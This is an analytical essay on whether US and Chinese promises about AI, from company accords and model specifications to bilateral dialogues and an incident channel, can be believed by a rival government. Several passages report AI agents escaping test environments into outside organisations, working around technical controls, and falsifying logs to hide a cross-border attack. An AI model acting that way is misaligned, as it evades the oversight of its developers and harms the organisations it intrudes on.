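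On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary system works like a licensing system.

This episode shows a foreign government that Washington is able to take a model off the market. The foreign government can't tell what would make Washington do so again, because it hasn't seen the rules. The withdrawal isn't evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to keep its best models away from rivals, and taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop the government from using it.

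On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

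The accord became somewhat more informative on 3 December, when the White House announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders could notice if a company failed to name an auditor, even if they couldn't judge the audit. The companies also said they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. This commitment is weaker because a company that missed the date could say it had tried.

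Congress could replace these arrangements with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
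- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to others unintentionally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give a foreign government a published law to study instead of a company's own rules. But they concern what companies do, and the regulator would belong to the same executive branch whose intentions a rival wants to know.

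### When the promise comes from the wrong party

A company can keep all its promises without restraining its government, which may buy or commandeer the company's systems. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also think the government might become more closely involved with AI companies.

A government may need only one willing supplier. Suppose six developers promise never to help attack another country, and each has a 90% chance of refusing if its government asks. If they decide independently, the chance that all six refuse is only 53%. To reduce the risk that at least one agrees to 10%, the most the rival could tolerate in the formal model, each developer would need to be more than 98% likely to refuse. In practice their decisions would be linked, since a government that could compel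 one company could probably compel the others.

A government's promise may not cover its companies either. A president could sincerely promise not to hack Chinese networks while an American company's test agent was breaking into one. Engadget reports that Anthropic's models also escaped from their test environments and got into three outside organisations. In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

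A rival that suffered such an intrusion would have to decide whether the government had lied or a company had lost control of its AI. An honest account from the company could help, and company declarations may be most useful to a foreign government in this situation. But SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and the report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. A diplomatic crisis could escalate well before another government saw the report.

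### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

Patell and Guest propose using the companies' own systems to make a government's promise more credible. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, so that a model would resist helping anyone threaten another state's survival.

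Patell and Guest think such a clause would be a useful signal even if officials could get around it. They suggest that the government adopt a public process for changing specifications, audit its use of any model with the clause removed, and let as few people as possible use that model. Each step would make a breach slightly more difficult or embarrassing, but this is a small deterrent compared with what an aggressive state might gain from a decisive advantage.

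Without such a process, the developer can simply revise the document. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its specification around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) argues that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out. The revision had nothing to do with sovereignty, but it shows how freely a company can restructure the whole document. A sovereignty clause would probably last longer among the firm boundaries OpenAI still sets than among detailed rules. A rival would also want it there, because a model using its own judgement might accept an official's argument that an attack was defensive.

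Training may also fail to make the model obey the clause, and guarantees that a model will refuse have the same weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself warned that capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that "no human directed". Even an obedient model may be unable to tell whether a request to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid comes from the grid's owner or an attacker.

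The version of a model that the military uses matters most to a rival government, and it may differ from the one the public can test. Developers already give the American testing centre less restricted models. A company could likewise keep its public promise to respect sovereignty while the armed forces used a version not trained to do so.

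## What governments have said to each other about AI, 2022 to 2026

Company promises don't cover military uses of AI, so a rival state also has to read what governments have told each other. The table compares the main declarations since 2022 relevant to relations between the United States and China. None is a treaty or sets a penalty for a breach.

| Declaration | Form | Did the other side publish a matching text? | Could outsiders see a breach? |
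|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge on nuclear weapons (2022) | Joint paper at a treaty conference | No | Hardly ever |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Text open to any state | No | Missing policies, yes; misuse of weapons, rarely |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Two separate summaries of a meeting | Yes | Hardly ever |
| REAIM principles (February 2026) | Text endorsed by 35 states | Neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed it | As for the 2023 declaration |
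| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Two separate summaries of a summit | Yes, except for the name | Sometimes |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | American television interview | No | Hardly ever |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the order to launch to the systems that warn of an attack. The three governments called this their long-standing policy, so announcing it did not require them to change anything. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge, but neither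 did.

China accepted something narrower six months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that President Xi had backed the idea of an emergency channel for AI when he met President Biden in California in 2023. But when American officials arrived for talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A proposal for mutual restraint can therefore look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

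When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government then published its own official summary of the meeting. A Vietnamese report, Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, notes that Beijing's summary repeated the position in the American one. American officials can therefore quote China's own text back to it, which they can't do with a promise that only Washington has reported.

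Like the American defence act for 2025, the statement leaves open how much AI may shape a leader's decision. It therefore doesn't go as far as the Los Angeles Times suggests in calling it an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. If either government ever learned that the other had a system that could recommend a launch, the two could easily disagree about whether it broke the promise.

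Biden had two months left in office. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested. The two governments did not hold formal talks on AI again until September 2026.

### Declarations open to every government

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train the people who operate the systems and keep the ability to switch them off. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not.

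These are mainly declarations about process. A foreign analyst can check whether an endorsing state has published a policy on military AI, but seldom whether its officers follow it. The February text also repeated the 2022 pledge on nuclear weapons, but the November text left it out. The United States kept the pledge as its own policy, but other governments did not take it on by endorsing the declaration.

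The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produced a series of texts with different signatories:

- At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments endorsed a general call to action. Both the United States and China were among them.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States did so and China didn't.
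- At A Coruña, in Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them. The United States and China both stayed out.

The principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and call for clear chains of command, testing and risk assessments. They also encourage governments to share information about their oversight, but only when consistent with national security, so a state can endorse them and disclose very little.

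The number of endorsements may have fallen partly because the texts became more demanding, and so more informative. But the United States also had a new president who disliked international rules on AI, and other governments may have seen less point in a text without the two leading powers. At the summit, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind countries that ignore them. Beijing can learn little from the 35 endorsements about the US military, the one it worries about most.

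Votes at the United Nations show a change in the American position more clearly. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with American support. A year later it adopted another by 164 to 6, but the United States voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea. The United States also opposed a new resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, despite its pledges on the subject in 2022 and 2024.

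That last vote is weak evidence about Washington's nuclear plans if the Trump administration would probably have voted no regardless. It opposed a great many UN resolutions that autumn, on subjects from development to disarmament. A Chinese analyst could still take the vote as a sign that Washington was preparing to abandon human control.

### The agreements of September 2026

The US government became more interested in talks with China in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack. Just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. China then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state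 media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a commerce ministry statement that places the dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks. Bessent and He can arrange for governments to exchange warnings, but neither commands military forces. The dialogue may also depend on the state of trade relations, although it has continued through several disputes so far.

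Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit appeared on the night of 25 September, Washington time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it as announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The summary from China's official news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same two commitments and the same plan to meet again in November. In substance, the two texts match about as closely as those of 2024.

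The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, but China's foreign ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence". When journalists asked about this, the ministry replied that China respected the American wording and that countries could discuss the matter and seek consensus, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. China would have little need to seek consensus on a term it had already agreed to. Although the name itself is trivial, the episode shows that the White House may announce an agreement that Beijing hasn't put in writing, and that Beijing may avoid contradicting it.

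The ministry was just as careful when asked about the dialogue on 28 September. A reporter suggested that a narrow channel for warnings was closer to the American approach than to China's proposals for global governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. China can therefore take part in the dialogue without giving up its claim to speak for countries that want broader rules.

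Before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". He put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

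These remarks are consistent with the written agreement, since neither government had promised to slow down, and they probably made it more believable. Trump was telling American voters and investors that he had conceded nothing in the race, and a president who intends to win it could still want to keep a promise to exchange warnings. A promise to slow down, made in the same week, would have been very hard to believe.

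### What the incident channel could reveal

The incident channel is the only one of these commitments that one government might catch the other breaking. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and investigators traced it, Beijing would know whether Washington had sent a warning. But Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking the commitment only if the two governments had agreed which incidents to report, and they have published no threshold for reporting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

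Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. A cross-border attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments have much less reason to be honest about deliberate attacks.

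The Hugging Face attack also shows why a well-meaning government might send its warning late. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. In the reporting model, the sender knows how severe an incident is and chooses what to admit. In a case like this, the company may not know the severity for days, and its government will find out even later.

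The two countries' record with hotlines suggests another weakness. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence ministry refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A military hotline had existed for about 15 years, but Beijing was angry and saw no benefit in answering. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which suggests they thought the existing arrangements needed improvement.

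AI warnings may fare better because the receiver needs them to protect its own networks. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, although its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If an alert described exactly how an agent broke in, the receiver could use the same method.

### Bessent's account of the November meeting

Bessent raised expectations for the next round in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

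In the interview, Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

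| Example | Humans involved in any decision | No autonomy in major actions | Human involved in launching major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Breach | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general sends out drones that choose targets for three days | Breach | Depends on "major" | Allowed |
| An AI agent starts a cyberattack on a power grid by itself | Breach | Probably a breach | Breach if the attack counts as a military operation |

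Both navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person would be too slow. If the leaders had literally agreed to the first version, both governments would have been in breach immediately. An analyst should therefore assume the narrowest version unless the governments publish something firmer. That version would permit almost everything either military is known to be building, as long as an officer gave the order to begin. An accused government could also name an officer afterwards, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the officer hadn't been involved.

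The Chinese account, by contrast, describes a proposal by Xi rather than a joint decision. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries Xinhua's version, in which Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His proposal concerns AI in general, and Xinhua's account doesn't attribute any agreement on military decisions to him.

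VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement on human control. Yet that same day, after a three-way meeting with President Putin, the two leaders joined him in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). They could have issued two sentences on military AI as well, in that declaration or separately.

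Xi may still have said roughly what Bessent reported. Chinese leaders sometimes say things in private that they don't want in their own record. When Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the White House wrote that both opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. China's main summary of the meeting left this out, presumably to avoid embarrassing Russia. Beijing doesn't seem to have denied Bessent's account, but its silence is weak evidence that it agrees, given its diplomatic answer about "super intelligence". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

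That week the American president told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the Asia-Pacific summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". One can reconcile these statements, since a bilateral rule isn't a global one, but a listener in Beijing would have trouble telling which of them would guide future decisions.

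American actions were easier to interpret. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These actions are consistent with a promise to involve humans, but they show Beijing that Washington intends to keep its lead and field more autonomous weapons, which was already the most likely interpretation.

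A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. By early December neither government appears to have published an account of that session or confirmed that it took place. If it did, the silence could mean officials are saving the results for their leaders. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), less than a month before the two countries' trade truce expires.

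### What it has cost to drop an AI commitment

Governments have already abandoned several AI commitments, and it is hard to find anyone who penalized them for it. The United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI, reversed its UN vote on autonomous weapons and did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text after endorsing the previous two. Within eight months of the REAIM summit in Spain, China had nonetheless agreed to a new dialogue with the United States, and Britain was still testing American models. China endorsed the call to action in The Hague but declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, also with no visible consequence.

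In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries, including China, had accepted. The refusal was awkward because Britain had hosted the first such summit in 2023, and campaigners criticised it. A later prime minister nonetheless called for an international agreement on AI in November 2026.

There is no good reason to think that a UN vote on autonomous weapons contributed to the Republicans' setbacks in the 2026 midterm elections.

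These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Declining a new text isn't the same as breaking an old promise, and most of the texts were too vague for anyone to have relied on them. As with audience costs, the cases we can observe may be the ones in which states had little to lose. Some of the damage may also be invisible. If a Chinese official now assumes that any American promise on AI will last only until the next election, the United States has lost credibility even though China never retaliated.

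The United States did openly penalise China for breaking a promise on a different subject. In September 2015 Xi stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, the disputed reefs in the South China Sea where it was building bases. China later put missiles there and called them defensive. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, explicitly citing Xi's promise. In 2020 the State Department was still complaining about the broken promise.

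This is fairly good evidence that a rival remembers a leader's assurance and holds it against him. But missing a naval exercise was a small penalty compared with the gain of fortified islands, and China kept the missiles. The United States could also prove the breach with satellite photographs, but photographs would not show that a targeting system no longer required an officer's approval.

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether such memories affect later crises. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how governments judged their opponents' threats before the Second World War and during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. It found that they looked at the opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to its record. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials took his threats more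 seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) replied with statistical evidence that states were more likely to face new challenges after backing down.

Both findings concern threats. Alliance promises may be a closer comparison for assurances, and Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that states whose leaders had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. But states choose their allies, while the United States and China have to deal with each other whatever they think of each other's honesty, so neither can realistically punish the other by refusing all future agreements.

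### Leaders and states

The consequences of a broken promise also depend on whether the bad reputation attaches to the leader or the state. In survey experiments, Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth (2018) found that people gave more weight to a country's past behaviour if the same leader was still in charge, especially if that leader had a lot of influence over decisions. Reputation therefore seems to attach partly to the leader and partly to the state.

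Sartori's condition for honesty is that the chance of a lie being discovered, times the value of being believed, must exceed the gain from lying. Suppose a lie would gain a leader as much as one year of being believed is worth. Trump has about two years left in office, so if his reputation doesn't carry over to his successor, he should tell the truth only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. A leader who expected to rule for another ten years should tell the truth if the chance was above 10%. On this reasoning, Xi has more to lose than Trump from a lie about AI, provided somebody could discover it.

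If reputation attaches to the state, an American president who cared about successors would have reason to protect the country's reputation beyond their own term. But a reputation that stays with the leader could also help Trump's successor. *Honest Threats* (2002), by Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith, showed that voters can then restore their country's credibility by replacing a leader whom others have caught lying. Voters therefore have a reason to punish a leader who lies, which makes the leader's word more reliable. China has no comparable way to start afresh, so a breach by Xi would do China more harm, but Chinese officials would have little power to prevent one.

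American promises on AI have so far been tied to the people who made them. The Biden administration's work on military AI didn't carry over to the next administration, and the present dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, He and the two presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more institutional. If the dialogue continues under a different treasury secretary, that will show it is more than a personal arrangement.

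### Whether repetition builds trust

One argument for repeating modest statements is that Washington and Beijing know little about each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. Officials who have met five times know whom to call and what the other side means by an "incident". Repetition also gives people inside each government a text to cite. For example, a Chinese officer who doubts the wisdom of an automated launch system can cite the president's public endorsement of human control without seeming disloyal.

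None of this requires either side to believe the other is restrained. As in the nuclear stag hunt, if two governments nearly trust each other on this subject, each may need only slightly more confidence that the other will keep people in charge.

The case against is that repeating cheap talk doesn't make it harder to fake. In the earlier example, a bland declaration raised a rival's confidence only from 50% to 51%. If each statement were independent evidence, five would raise it to 57%. But a government that is willing to mislead once will usually do so five times, so the fifth statement adds almost nothing.

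The declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won illustrates both arguments. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the phrase in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Within eight weeks, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had put his nuclear forces on special alert. The phrase hadn't stopped him from making nuclear threats, but it gave other governments familiar language for opposing them, which the White House used in its account of the Bali meeting that November. Russia didn't use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but it had many reasons not to, and nobody can tell how much that opposition contributed.

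Repeating a statement makes a change of wording noticeable, whether or not the listener trusts the speaker. Xi said in both September and November 2026 that AI must remain under human control. Suppose an American analyst is 90% confident that this is still Chinese policy. The analyst thinks Chinese officials would include the phrase in 95% of summit readouts if it is, and in 70% if the leadership is about to abandon it. Finding the phrase in the readout from Miami should raise the analyst's confidence only to 92%, while not finding it should lower that confidence to 60%.
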